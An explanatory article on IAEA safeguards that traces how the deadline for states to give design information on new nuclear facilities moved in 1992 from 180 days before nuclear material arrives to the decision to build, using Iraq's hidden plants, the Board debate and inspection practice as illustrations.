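# Early provision of design information to the IAEA before nuclear facility construction

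## Nuclear safeguards, design information and the original 180-day rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It does this through accounting, reporting and inspection measures called safeguards. To apply them at a reactor or an enrichment plant, the agency must know how the plant works and where material will move through it, so states must send it design information about each plant.

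The deadline for giving the IAEA design information about a new plant changed in 1992. Until then, states had to provide it at least 180 days before nuclear material first entered the plant. Since then, the IAEA has asked for the first information as soon as a state decides to build the plant or to authorise its construction, whichever is earlier. Both deadlines are set in Code 3.1 of a technical document that each state agrees with the agency, so specialists refer to the original and the modified Code 3.1.

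The original and modified deadlines can fall years apart. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report by the agency's Director General, gives an example. In 2003 Iran told the agency that it planned a fuel fabrication plant at Esfahan, with construction due that year, commissioning in 2006 and operation in 2007. If the first uranium had arrived for commissioning, the original deadline would have fallen in 2005 or 2006, when the plant would have been close to complete, whereas the modified deadline came before construction began.

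### The treaty, the agreement and the Subsidiary Arrangements

The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, authorises the agency to apply safeguards, but even a member state must consent to them separately, usually by concluding a safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2013).

Most states' duty to conclude a safeguards agreement comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force on 5 March 1970. Article III.1 requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all source and special fissionable material (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but all five have voluntarily offered to accept safeguards.

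The NPT contains no inspection procedures. States and the IAEA set those out in comprehensive safeguards agreements, which are modelled on *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. A committee open to all IAEA members drafted it after the NPT came into force. Part I contains the basic undertakings and Part II the procedures. Individual agreements follow its paragraphs closely, so Article 42 of Iran's agreement, for example, corresponds to paragraph 42.

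The Subsidiary Arrangements sit below the agreement and specify how the state and the agency will carry out its procedures. Under paragraph 40, both sides should try to bring them into force within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force. The agency works from its own model text, *Subsidiary Arrangement* (1974), which has two components. The general part applies to the whole state and contains the contact points, forms and time limits, including Code 3.1. A separate facility attachment for each plant sets details such as how often routine inspections take place and which points inspectors may visit.

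This bottom layer is easier to change than the ones above it. Under paragraph 39, the state and the agency can agree to revise the Subsidiary Arrangements without amending the safeguards agreement, and the model text provides for doing so by exchange of notes. The IAEA notes in its guidance for national authorities that the arrangements can differ from state to state and do not need the approval of the agency's governing board. A deadline in Code 3.1 can therefore be changed without a new treaty, but each state has to agree to the change separately.

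### What counts as a facility

INFCIRC/153 defines seven kinds of plant as facilities: reactors, critical facilities (low-power assemblies for experiments with chain reactions), conversion plants, fabrication plants, reprocessing plants, isotope separation plants and separate storage installations. Any other place is also a facility if people there customarily use more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material.

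The effective kilogram is a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For plutonium it equals the ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 25 kilograms at 20 per cent make one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2²), as do 400 kilograms at 5 per cent. Natural uranium has a fixed factor of 0.0001, so ten tonnes make one effective kilogram. A hospital or university laboratory with less than one effective kilogram is a "location outside facilities" and has lighter duties.

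A reactor meets the first test even when it holds no nuclear material. According to the IAEA's 2013 guide, the list of facilities that a state submits once its agreement enters into force must include plants that hold no nuclear material and plants still under construction. Safeguards under these agreements do not, however, apply to material in mining or ore processing. The Director General's 2003 report on Iran also treated two other kinds of site as outside the definition of a facility: plants that produce heavy water, which some reactors need, and workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. No version of Code 3.1 applies to those sites.

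### What design information contains and what it is for

Under paragraph 43, the state identifies the facility and gives its general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location. As far as feasible, it describes the layout of important equipment and the form, location and flow of nuclear material. It also describes the features relevant to material accounting, containment and surveillance, and the operator's procedures for measuring and counting the material. The state submits most of this on a standard form, the design information questionnaire (DIQ). Paragraph 44 adds the names of those responsible for accounting and the safety rules that inspectors must follow on site. Under paragraph 45, the state must report relevant modifications early enough for the agency to adjust its procedures.

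The uses of design information in paragraph 46 are mostly preparations for accounting for nuclear material. The agency uses the design to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones for which it can determine every transfer of material in or out and count the stock when necessary. It also selects the key measurement points, sets the timing of physical inventories and the records the operator must keep, and decides where to place seals, cameras and other devices. The results go into the Subsidiary Arrangements, so the answers to the design questionnaire become the basis for a facility attachment with binding inspection procedures. Under paragraph 47, the agency re-examines the design when operating conditions or safeguards technology change.

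Paragraph 48 allows the agency to send inspectors, in co-operation with the state, to compare the plant with what the state has declared. They must give at least a week's notice and avoid hampering or delaying construction. The second condition suggests that the drafters expected some visits before plants were finished.

### Secrecy, and who decides what

Because states were handing over drawings of commercially valuable plants, INFCIRC/153 contains several protections. Under paragraph 5, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may not pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, with two narrow exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, and it may publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the Board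 so decides and the states concerned agree.

Paragraph 8 lets the agency ask only for the minimum information needed to safeguard the material. If a state regards some design information as especially sensitive, it can require the inspectors to examine it on the state's premises. The documents then never leave the country, but they must remain available for further examination. Under paragraph 46, a state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process step. The agency then compares what enters that step with what leaves it.

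The IAEA Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Director General, negotiates the Subsidiary Arrangements, examines the questionnaires, sends the inspectors and reports what they find. The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, takes the political decisions. It can call on a state to take an action that the Board considers essential and urgent for verification (paragraph 18). If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly (paragraph 19), but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

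The Board has wide discretion in dealing with non-compliance. The term "non-compliance" in the Statute has no special definition and does not require the Board to take any particular action, according to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), which was delivered to the Board. A state that sends a questionnaire late therefore faces no automatic penalty.

### The original Code 3.1

Paragraph 42 covers when a state must provide design information. For an existing facility, the state provides it while negotiating the Subsidiary Arrangements. For a new facility, the Subsidiary Arrangements set the time limit, but the information must come "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility". The paragraph does not specify a number of days or mention the decision to build or the start of construction.

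The original Code 3.1 called for a state to provide design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material was introduced into the facility. For a new location outside facilities, the state could provide the information together with its report that material had been received there. The Director General's 2003 report describes this as the standard text until 1992.

That report also gives 1976 as the year the wording took effect for Iran, but the rule itself is older. In his 2009 statement, the Legal Adviser told the Board that the earlier version had been accepted as satisfying Article 42 for "some 22 years" before 1992. That would date it to 1970, when the committee on INFCIRC/153 had only begun its work, so the figure is probably rounded. The IAEA model had already reached its fifth revision by 12 March 1974. From these documents, the rule can be dated only roughly, to the early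 1970s.

Not every set of arrangements used 180 days. In 1979 the European Commission asked the Council of the European Communities to approve arrangements between the United Kingdom, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community, which runs its own inspections. The Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) contains a Code 3.1 with the familiar structure but much shorter periods. Design information for a new facility was due 30 days before it was scheduled to start operating, along with a complete proposal for its facility attachment. Notice of significant modifications was due 15 days before completion.

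Britain was a special case because it was a nuclear-weapon state that had volunteered for safeguards and already had Euratom inspectors in its plants. But the Commission called the general part "fully comparable" with the one for the seven Euratom members without nuclear weapons, among them West Germany and Italy. This makes it less likely that very short notice was unique to Britain, though it does not prove that the same 30 days applied to the seven. The draft also counted back from the start of operation, not from the arrival of nuclear material as the standard text did. A reactor needs its fuel on site before it can start, so, read literally, the draft meant the information could have come after the first delivery, which would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 42.

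### Why six months looked sufficient

The 180-day rule makes sense for a system that was designed to track declared material. Paragraph 28 defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. "Timely" relates to how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a form usable in a weapon, and that period cannot begin at a facility that has no material yet.

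The main tool, under paragraph 29, is material accountancy, which comes down to two sums for each material balance area:

book inventory = last physical inventory + increases − decreases

material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical inventory

Suppose a plant counts 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. Its books should show 550 kilograms. If the next count finds 548, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for, and inspectors must judge whether measurement error can explain the difference. Under Paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of the agency's verification work is a statement of the amount unaccounted for, with its limits of accuracy. Before the plant receives its first nuclear material, all of these quantities are zero.

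Before that delivery, the agency needed time to study the questionnaire, define the material balance areas, negotiate the facility attachment and arrange for its seals and instruments. Half a year was a reasonable allowance for this work. If the period had been longer, the agency would have received drawings that the engineers might still change. A longer period would also have fit poorly with the limits that states had written into INFCIRC/153, under which the agency may request only the minimum information it needs and must avoid undue interference in peaceful nuclear work.

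The 180-day rule was weak because the deadline depended on an event that the state controlled. A government could spend several years building an enrichment plant and installing the machines without having to report it until 180 days before it planned to bring in uranium. If it then postponed the uranium, the deadline moved too. In the meantime, inspectors could not use paragraph 48, because it lets them verify design information that a state has provided, and the state had not yet provided any. The agency could request a special inspection if it found a state's information inadequate, but it had to consult the state and get its agreement before gaining access to additional locations. If they could not agree, the matter could go to the Board. In practice the agency depended on states to report their plants before using them, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden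 a weapons programme from them.

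## 1991 to 1992: why the IAEA Board moved the deadline to the decision to build

Iraq concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1972, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared plants without detecting a weapons programme. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the agency far wider inspection rights there. Within months, inspectors found several nuclear plants that Iraq had never reported, some still under construction. Less than a year after those inspections began, the Board of Governors moved the deadline for providing design information to the decision to build.

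### What the inspectors found in Iraq

The first team worked mainly at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre, where it checked Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991. According to the IAEA, the team also made one short-notice visit to Tarmiya, a site that a special UN commission had picked out. At least one government had suspected Tarmiya before the war. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that the team had instructions to look there for uranium enrichment by centrifuge.

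Tarmiya was an enrichment plant, but it used a different method, electromagnetic isotope separation. A magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms, the ones needed for a bomb, follow a tighter curve, so the machine can collect them separately. The feed material is uranium tetrachloride. An inspection report circulated by the United Nations concluded that Iraq could have made roughly enough of it to supply Tarmiya at full installed capacity. By the time of the war, Tarmiya was working with nuclear material. A second plant of the same type, at Ash Sharqat, was at an advanced stage of construction but had not received any.

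The discoveries at Tuwaitha were more awkward for the agency because its inspectors were already visiting the site. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory there. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into several compounds, tested electromagnetic separation equipment and worked on neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. On routine visits, inspectors could enter only agreed "strategic points" inside the declared facilities, so they could not readily look into the neighbouring buildings.

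In the summer of 1991, later teams inspected Al Jesira, which made feed material for enrichment, and Al Furat, which the United Nations described as intended for producing centrifuges. The programme also included a centre at Al Atheer for designing and making weapons.

### What Iraq hid and what it could leave unreported

On 18 July 1991 the Board condemned Iraq for violating its safeguards agreement. Most of the evidence concerned nuclear material. France's governor (its representative on the Board) listed this evidence at a September 1991 meeting, recorded in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Iraq had hidden about 100 tons of natural uranium as uranium dioxide, 2.5 tons as uranium tetrachloride and about 500 grams of uranium hexafluoride with an average enrichment of 4 per cent. It had also made three grams of plutonium by irradiating about 11 kilograms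 of uranium in a safeguarded facility.

Iraq replied that the plutonium was an insignificant quantity from an experiment. Germany's governor answered that the agency might well have exempted such a small amount if Iraq had reported it, but Iraq had not. The safeguards agreement required Iraq to report the material wherever it was, so the 180-day rule had no bearing on this dispute.

Iraq's obligations differed from plant to plant. The table compares what it had to report to the IAEA in early 1991 under the original Code 3.1 with what it would have had to report if the modified version had already applied.

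| Site | Condition in early 1991 | Original deadline | Modified deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jesira (uranium conversion) | Working with nuclear material | Missed | Missed |
| Tarmiya (enrichment) | Working with nuclear material | Missed | Missed |
| Ash Sharqat (enrichment) | Advanced construction, no nuclear material | Not yet due | Missed |
| Al Qaim (uranium ore concentrate) | Had produced more than 100 tons | None | None |
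| Workshops for enrichment machinery | Had made parts | None | None |

Ash Sharqat is the clearest example of the gap in the original rule. Iraq had nearly finished building an enrichment plant there for a weapons programme, but Rosenthal and colleagues write that its Subsidiary Arrangements placed it under "no firm obligation" to report the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Paragraph 42 still called for information as early as possible, but it set no date after which the agency could call a state late.

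Al Furat and Al Atheer are weaker examples than Ash Sharqat, although Rosenthal and colleagues put all three in the same category. If Al Furat was only going to manufacture centrifuges, it was a workshop, not a facility, so no version of Code 3.1 covered it. Al Atheer was a weapons plant, and whether it counted as a facility would have depended on how much nuclear material it was to use.

France's governor also complained that Iraq had concealed the places where it built its separation machines and centrifuges. He cited Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare these places, rather than the safeguards agreement. Much of what shocked governments in 1991 was therefore subject to neither the old deadline nor the new one.

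### From the Secretariat's proposal to the Board's decision

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told a US Senate committee in 1991 that the inspections in Iraq had shown how to give safeguards "sharper teeth". He wanted more information about states' nuclear activities, access to suspicious locations and a clear route to the Security Council. In January 1992 a British minister told Parliament that the European Community and others had put forward proposals but that there were no firm decisions yet (Hansard, 1992).

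The Secretariat sent its first paper, GOV/2554, to the Board in November 1991. One attachment dealt with special inspections. Another, on design information, proposed that states send preliminary information about a plant as soon as they decided to build it, authorise its construction or modify it, and add more during construction and testing. The Secretariat's stated aims were to make it harder for a state to bring a plant to the point of operation without the agency's knowledge, to remove doubt about whether the state intended to place the plant under safeguards, and to gain time to plan inspections.

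The IAEA also complained that states that did declare their plants had come to send design information only 30 to 180 days before nuclear material arrived. By then, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, a plant is often too far along for inspectors to check details that are easy to see only earlier. For example, they may have no simple way to confirm the route of a pipe once a wall covers it.

According to the IAEA Director General's report *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), the Board discussed the proposal in December 1991, the Secretariat revised it, and the Board endorsed the revised recommendations in February 1992, at a session that opened on the 24th. The Secretariat reissued the approved text on 1 April as GOV/2554/Attachment 2/Rev.2.

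Under the Board's decision, a state informs the agency when it decides to build and sends further information as the design develops. It then completes the design questionnaire twice. The first version, based on the construction plans, is due at least 180 days before construction starts. The second describes the plant as built and is due at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives, which was the old deadline.

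The approved text does not mention Iraq. It refers to creating confidence in a plant's peaceful purpose, but the detailed reasons it gives concern preparation. With early information, the agency could suggest design features that make safeguards easier, develop new techniques where a plant needed them, plan its budget, and agree with the operator on when to install equipment and when inspectors should visit. The Director General gave more weight to detection in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1993), which describes the main objective of the reforms as a better ability to find undeclared activities. For preparation, the agency needs detailed drawings from the state, while for detection it mostly needs to know that a plant exists and where it is.

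### Changing the deadline without changing a treaty

Because the deadline was in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the Board could act quickly by endorsing a new standard text, which the Secretariat then had to ask each state to adopt. The new text revised Code 3.1 for new plants and Code 2.2 of the facility attachments for changes to existing plants.

In its decision, the Board "called upon" all states with comprehensive safeguards agreements to supply the early information, and asked those states and the Secretariat to adapt the Subsidiary Arrangements where appropriate. Under the decision, states should supply the information while they are still amending their arrangements. Otherwise, the decision would not have taken full effect until the slowest negotiations ended.

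Germany proposed this order in amendments that moved the call for information ahead of the request to change the arrangements. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the change was meant to show that safeguards agreements rank above Subsidiary Arrangements. It also supports a stronger reading, in which the duty to give early information comes from the agreement itself and the arrangements only set the dates. The Director General's 1992 report is harder to reconcile with that reading, because it says that adopting the recommendations "requires the amendment of the Subsidiary Arrangements". Neither document makes clear what a state must do if it refuses to amend them.

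The Secretariat still held that it already had the necessary authority. In 1996 it sorted a longer list of reforms into those it could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed a new legal instrument. The first group included early design information on plants that a government had decided to build, for which the Secretariat cited paragraphs 42, 45 and 49 of INFCIRC/153. The second included information about a state's wider long-term plans for developing its nuclear fuel cycle.

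### Who supported the change and who resisted it

The Director General's 1992 report dates the Board's debate to February, so the governors were responding to a text that the Secretariat had already revised in January. Rosenthal and colleagues, who summarise the debate from the Board's meeting records, instead present the governors' objections as the reason for that revision.

Britain, France, Russia and the United States fully endorsed the proposal, and China did not comment. As nuclear-weapon states, the five had no comprehensive safeguards agreements, so the new deadline would not apply to their own plants. The history, which the US Department of Energy funded, particularly credits the United States with pushing the wider reforms through, with regular consultations among allies and White House support.

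Most other parties to the NPT accepted the idea in principle, but those with large nuclear industries had to consider the cost to their companies. Germany, supported by Canada, Egypt and Cuba, argued that it would be hard to tell at the start of a project which information was relevant. Bulgaria noted that for plants designed abroad, a government would need the foreign partner's consent before passing on the information. This was the closest anyone in the summarised debate came to objecting on grounds of commercial secrecy.

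The revised text partly met the German point. It initially required only a plant's identity, character, purpose, capacity and location, plus whatever was already available on its layout and material flows. A government that has decided to build a plant can be expected to know those facts. The deadline for the full questionnaire was harder to defend. In March 1993, when Euratom was preparing a similar rule for its members, a British minister said that much of the design information might not be available nine months before construction started (Hansard, 1993). Nine months is longer than the IAEA's 180 days, but the same objection applies, and the British government had fully endorsed the change in the Board.

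Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested a compromise in which states would supply the information in stages, with a preliminary questionnaire before construction. The revised paper already proposed much the same approach.

Cost was the main concern of the Group of 77, an alliance of developing countries. Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines and Cuba all raised it, and India and Zaire argued that information from the earliest stage of design was too trivial and too expensive to collect. Cost mattered because many developing countries valued the IAEA mainly for its technical assistance and feared that inspections would take money from it. Britain pledged no additional resources for safeguards in the same session, according to Hansard (1992). That September, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1992), a draft resolution for the IAEA's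 General Conference, stated that stronger safeguards should not reduce the resources available for technical assistance.

A smaller group of states had stayed outside the NPT and had older agreements, modelled on INFCIRC/66, that covered only specified plants and materials. India and Pakistan argued that the existing rules were adequate and that the agency had failed to enforce them in states with comprehensive agreements. Cuba made an argument about sovereignty, stressing that safeguards agreements were voluntary. A state that had consented to inspections at certain plants did not want a Board decision to widen its duties. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the group's position to a wish to keep its limited arrangements unchanged.

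Belgium, by contrast, wanted the new measures to apply to every state. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT often made this argument, with some reason. The February decision was addressed only to states with comprehensive agreements, so it placed new demands on countries that had already put all their nuclear material under safeguards and none on the nuclear-weapon states, India or Pakistan.

### Would the new deadline have exposed Iraq?

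An earlier deadline almost certainly would not have exposed Iraq's hidden plants by itself. Code 3.1 depends on a state's own report, and Iraq had already concealed material and operating plants that the existing rules required it to declare. A government willing to hide Tarmiya after the old deadline had passed was very unlikely to report Ash Sharqat just because the deadline was earlier. Canada's governor made a similar point in September 1991, when he told the Board that INFCIRC/153 was not to blame for what he called a deliberate effort to get round Iraq's commitments.

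The new deadline would, however, have changed what outsiders could conclude from a building site. Suppose a government had given the IAEA photographs of Ash Sharqat in 1990, along with evidence that it was an enrichment plant. Under the original rule, Iraq could have said it would submit the design 180 days before bringing in uranium, and the agency could not have disproved this. Under the modified rule, the unreported construction would have been a breach even without proof that nuclear material was present.

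This advantage depends on someone finding the site and telling the agency. Before the war, governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its secret centrifuge programme but did not give the IAEA evidence of it. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the evidence may not have pointed to a particular location. They also doubt that the agency could have followed up a tip about Tarmiya in 1990 without much stronger proof, because inspectors would have needed to justify a special inspection.

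For that reason the Secretariat had put early notice and special inspections in one paper. Early notice would give the agency a list of planned plants to compare with other information, and special inspections would let it visit a place missing from the list. On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, but added that it expected them only on "rare occasions".

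The Board left out the Secretariat's language on information from third parties, including governments' intelligence, and Germany and Belgium objected. Germany's governor insisted that the Director General could use any information available to him after assessing it critically, and France read the agreed text the same way. But the text contained no such provision, even though intelligence from governments had led inspectors in Iraq to hidden equipment and, later, to the weapons programme's documents.

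## What the 1992 rule requires and how inspectors use early design information

By July 1992 the IAEA Secretariat had rewritten Code 3.1 to carry out the Board's February decision. The new version is a table of eleven items, each with its own deadline. It appears in the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), on a page dated 3 July 1992. Five of the items cover the stages of a new plant, starting with the decision to build it.

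Suppose a state decides on 1 March 2027 to build a power reactor. Construction starts on 1 June 2029, and the first fuel arrives on 1 September 2033. The state would then face these deadlines:

| Item | What the state provides | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.2 | Preliminary design information | As soon as it decides to build or to authorise building, whichever is earlier | 1 March 2027 |
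| 3.1.3 | Further design information | As the design develops | 2027 to 2033 |
| 3.1.4 | Completed DIQ based on preliminary construction plans | At least 180 days before construction starts | 3 December 2028 |
| 3.1.5 | Completed DIQ based on the plant as built | At least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives | 5 March 2033 |
| 3.1.6 | Proposed significant changes | As soon as it decides to modify the plant | On the date of each decision |

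Under the original rule, the IAEA might not have heard about this reactor until 5 March 2033. By then, 88 per cent of the time between the start of construction and the arrival of the fuel would have passed. Under the modified rule, the agency learns of the reactor six years earlier, 27 months before construction starts.

The gain is smaller for detailed drawings. The IAEA (2016) explains in a guide on reporting that several suppliers may bid for a plant, so there is often a long gap between the plan and an actual design. During that gap the state may have nothing to update, and the operator cannot start the questionnaire until it has chosen a supplier. In the example, the agency might know little more in November 2028 than it did in March 2027, but the first full questionnaire would still arrive more than four years before the old deadline.

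### The deadlines in detail

The revision also tightened the old deadline. The original text called for design information "normally not later than 180 days" before a plant was scheduled to receive nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran. The as-built questionnaire is now due "in any event" 180 days before the plant first receives nuclear material, so a state that needs more time has to get the agency's agreement.

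Item 3.1.4 requires a completed questionnaire to reach the agency 180 days before construction, so a state that starts construction less than 180 days after deciding to build will miss the deadline. If the government in the example had decided on 1 March 2029, three months before construction, its questionnaire would already have been overdue that day. It would have had to postpone construction or ask the agency for more time.

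Item 3.1.3 is harder to apply because it calls for information early in the "project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning phases", and companies usually define a project before they commit to building it. A state could therefore be expected to report on a phase that ended before its first notice was due. The sensible reading is probably that the duty begins with the decision to build, and the state then hands over whatever earlier work exists.

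Separate items cover changes to a completed plant. A state reports a significant change when it decides to make the change and again, with as-built data, when the work is done. It can leave smaller changes until its next report on the plant's nuclear material. If the builders change their plans during construction, the state reports this under 3.1.3, because 3.1.6 covers only changes to the data in an existing plant's questionnaire or in an as-built questionnaire.

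The 1992 revision also gave small users of nuclear material a stricter deadline. A new laboratory or hospital that counts as a location outside facilities must now be reported at least 180 days before it receives any material, rather than afterwards.

Because they have so little nuclear material, many states have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection procedures. In the current version of that protocol, the state agrees to notify the IAEA as soon as anyone decides to build a facility or authorise its construction. For these states, the duty therefore appears in both the protocol and the Subsidiary Arrangements. According to the IAEA's 2016 guide, the protocol stops operating once the state decides to build a facility, so the full inspection procedures then apply.

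### Confidential information, extensions and half-built plants

Four notes accompany the table. Under Note 1, a state should mark confidential information when providing it. If inspectors examine sensitive drawings on the state's premises, they may mark the documents as seen, so that the agency can recognise them later without having a copy.

Note 2 allows the state and the agency to agree on a later date if the state cannot provide full information by the deadline. The note applies to both questionnaires and to planned changes, but not to the preliminary notice under 3.1.2, which needs only basic facts. The later date is only for completing the information, which suggests the state should still send what it has on time.

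Under Note 3, a state that is unsure whether a new place counts as a facility should consult the agency before or when it decides to build there or use nuclear material there.

Under Note 4, a plant already under construction when a safeguards agreement enters into force counts as an existing facility, and the state must submit its questionnaire within 60 days. The note does not cover a state that has a long-standing agreement and accepts the modified rule while building a plant. Such a state has already decided to build, so it would presumably have to give notice at once, but the text does not state this.

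### What inspectors do with the information

The IAEA first studies the documents, a step it calls design information examination. It then sends inspectors to compare the plant with those documents, a step it calls design information verification (DIV). According to the IAEA's guide on supporting inspections, the examination starts long before builders pour concrete.

The agency asks for diagrams of each process, the capacity of each container, and floor layouts of the whole plant, including its utilities. For one large plant that would process nuclear material in bulk (as powder, liquid or gas), IAEA experts drew their own engineering diagrams from the operator's documents. They used these to trace the flow of material and to decide where to install instruments and how to divide the plant into material balance areas. When they reached a blending stage, they invited the blending engineer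 to meet with them.

On an early visit, inspectors may examine and photograph the empty moulds for concrete walls. Later, they walk through the building with the plans and look for features that the plans do not show. They measure rooms with laser range finders and may use three-dimensional laser scanners to map the pipes. They may also need to see a component at the supplier's factory if it will be out of reach once installed.

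In much of this work, inspectors look for ways the plant could be misused. A pipe missing from the drawings could carry material past a measurement point, and an oversized tank could let the operator process more than the state has declared. Inspectors therefore compare the volumes of vessels and the connections between them with the declared capacity. During construction of a store for spent reactor fuel, one of their main aims was to make sure that nobody could remove fuel through the concrete structure.

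Inspectors also have wider access during a DIV than on routine inspections. They can go beyond the agreed strategic points to other parts of the facility, including places without nuclear material, but this does not give them a right to search unrelated buildings nearby.

The agency draws up an essential equipment list for each plant, covering the items the plant needs to operate as declared. The state must report changes to these items in advance. The list is also useful decades later, because the agency treats a plant as decommissioned only after the operator has removed or disabled every listed item and taken away all the nuclear material.

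Advance notice of changes can be as important as notice of a new plant. In one case, an operator added ponds to a store that already held spent fuel. The agency needed to know that no one would remove fuel while contractors were moving equipment in and out, so the operator built a temporary wall between the old and new sections. A crane later blocked a camera's view, and workers replaced the ventilation ducts. Inspectors compared the store's dimensions with the drawings to confirm that the work had not created a new route for taking fuel out. If they had learned of the expansion only after it was finished, they would have had to establish what had happened to the fuel in the meantime.

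Between visits, the IAEA can monitor a site using satellite images. In its 2026 report on Iran, the agency reported regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles were doing, so it asked to visit. For a new plant, analysts can compare the images with the declared location, layout and schedule, and may ask about an extra building or an unexpectedly early excavation. Without a declaration, they could not tell that either departed from the plan.

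### Safeguards by design

Early information also lets the agency suggest changes while they are still cheap. In what the IAEA calls "safeguards by design", designers consider inspection needs from the first concept onwards, along with safety and security. This approach is voluntary, and Whitlock (2024) stresses that it doesn't replace the state's duty to provide early design information or add new requirements. The agency can therefore insist on receiving the drawings, but it can't insist that designers put a camera in a particular place at the concept stage.

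An operator can make the suggestions binding through a contract. The IAEA's 2016 guide describes how to include safeguards features in the bidding documents so that the supplier must deliver them. The operator has to do this before signing the contract, which is one practical reason to notify the agency when the decision to build is made. If the agency first heard about the plant six months before the fuel arrived, the operator would have to pay for alterations to a nearly finished building.

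The guide's most detailed example is a project to bury spent fuel in bedrock. Once the fuel is underground, inspectors will have very limited access to it, so they must verify all of it beforehand. The operator will seal the fuel into containers in hot cells, heavily shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material by remote control. After talks with the agency, the designers added openings in the cell walls for cameras and measuring instruments. According to the guide, making these openings in a finished cell would have been very costly and difficult. The designers also had to allow for replacing the equipment, because the plant is due to operate for more than a century.

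The United Arab Emirates reports a similar benefit at its Barakah nuclear power plant, where early planning with the IAEA let inspectors work with minimal disruption, according to APSN's *Safeguards Licencing at Nuclear Facilities in the UAE*. These examples come from the agency and from projects that chose to co-operate, and neither compares costs with a similar plant designed without such talks. The engineering argument is still convincing, because it is easier to leave an opening in a wall during construction than to drill through a radiation shield later.

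Companies have been slower to apply the idea to new kinds of reactor. In *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, Mayhew (2024) writes that the IAEA encourages the practice but cannot enforce it, and that how to apply it to specific types of plant is poorly understood. The problem matters most for small modular reactors, which companies hope to build from standard factory-made parts.

These reactors could give inspectors less time and access. The IAEA expects them to take less time to build, so a preliminary notice might precede the first fuel by much less than the six years in the example. Parts made in factories may also arrive on site already assembled. *IAEA Design Information Verification Authorities for Small Modular Reactors*, a paper by researchers from two US national laboratories, warns that this could make verification harder, because inspectors normally check components at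 the construction site before they become inaccessible.

Inspectors could visit the factory, but their right to do so is less clear. Paragraph 48 of INFCIRC/153 covers visits to facilities, and a factory that handles no nuclear material is not a facility. If the factory is in another country, the state buying the reactor cannot grant access either. The buyer and the agency would probably need an arrangement with the manufacturer before production starts.

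A standard design also exists before any state decides to build it. The modified rule does not require the developer's government to report a reactor that exists only as a design, even if the developer hopes to sell dozens. In a conference paper, Whitlock and his co-authors argue that the IAEA must be ready to safeguard new technology before anyone deploys it, so it needs to talk directly to designers.

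Some developers have begun to do this. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design*, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute said its SMART100 would be the first small modular reactor design with a formal safeguards report submitted to the IAEA.

The European Union has gone further with a 2025 regulation that requires developers of new or modified plants to take Euratom's safeguards into account during design and to send the European Commission detailed information at that stage. Abravito's *Newcleo submits its SMR design to Euratom for safeguards assessment* describes how Newcleo, a French-based company, submitted its lead-cooled reactor design under this regulation. Because the duty falls on the developer, the Commission can examine a design without waiting for a national government to forward it. However, this duty to Euratom does not change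 what Code 3.1 requires of states.

### When has a state decided to build?

Code 3.1 does not define "decision", and the IAEA's guides repeat the wording without narrowing it. A large reactor may need cabinet approval, a parliamentary vote, an investment decision by an electricity company, a supplier contract and a construction licence, and these steps can be years apart. If the cabinet in the example approved the reactor on 1 March 2027 but the electricity company committed its money a year later, the government could argue that the notice was not due until March 2028.

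The words "whichever is earlier" mean that a state cannot wait for the construction licence if the builder has already decided to go ahead. The IAEA's 2016 guide also assumes that states will probably still be waiting for a licence when they start to update their preliminary information. But neither the rule nor the guide makes clear whether a political commitment is enough to count as a decision to build when the project still has no money.

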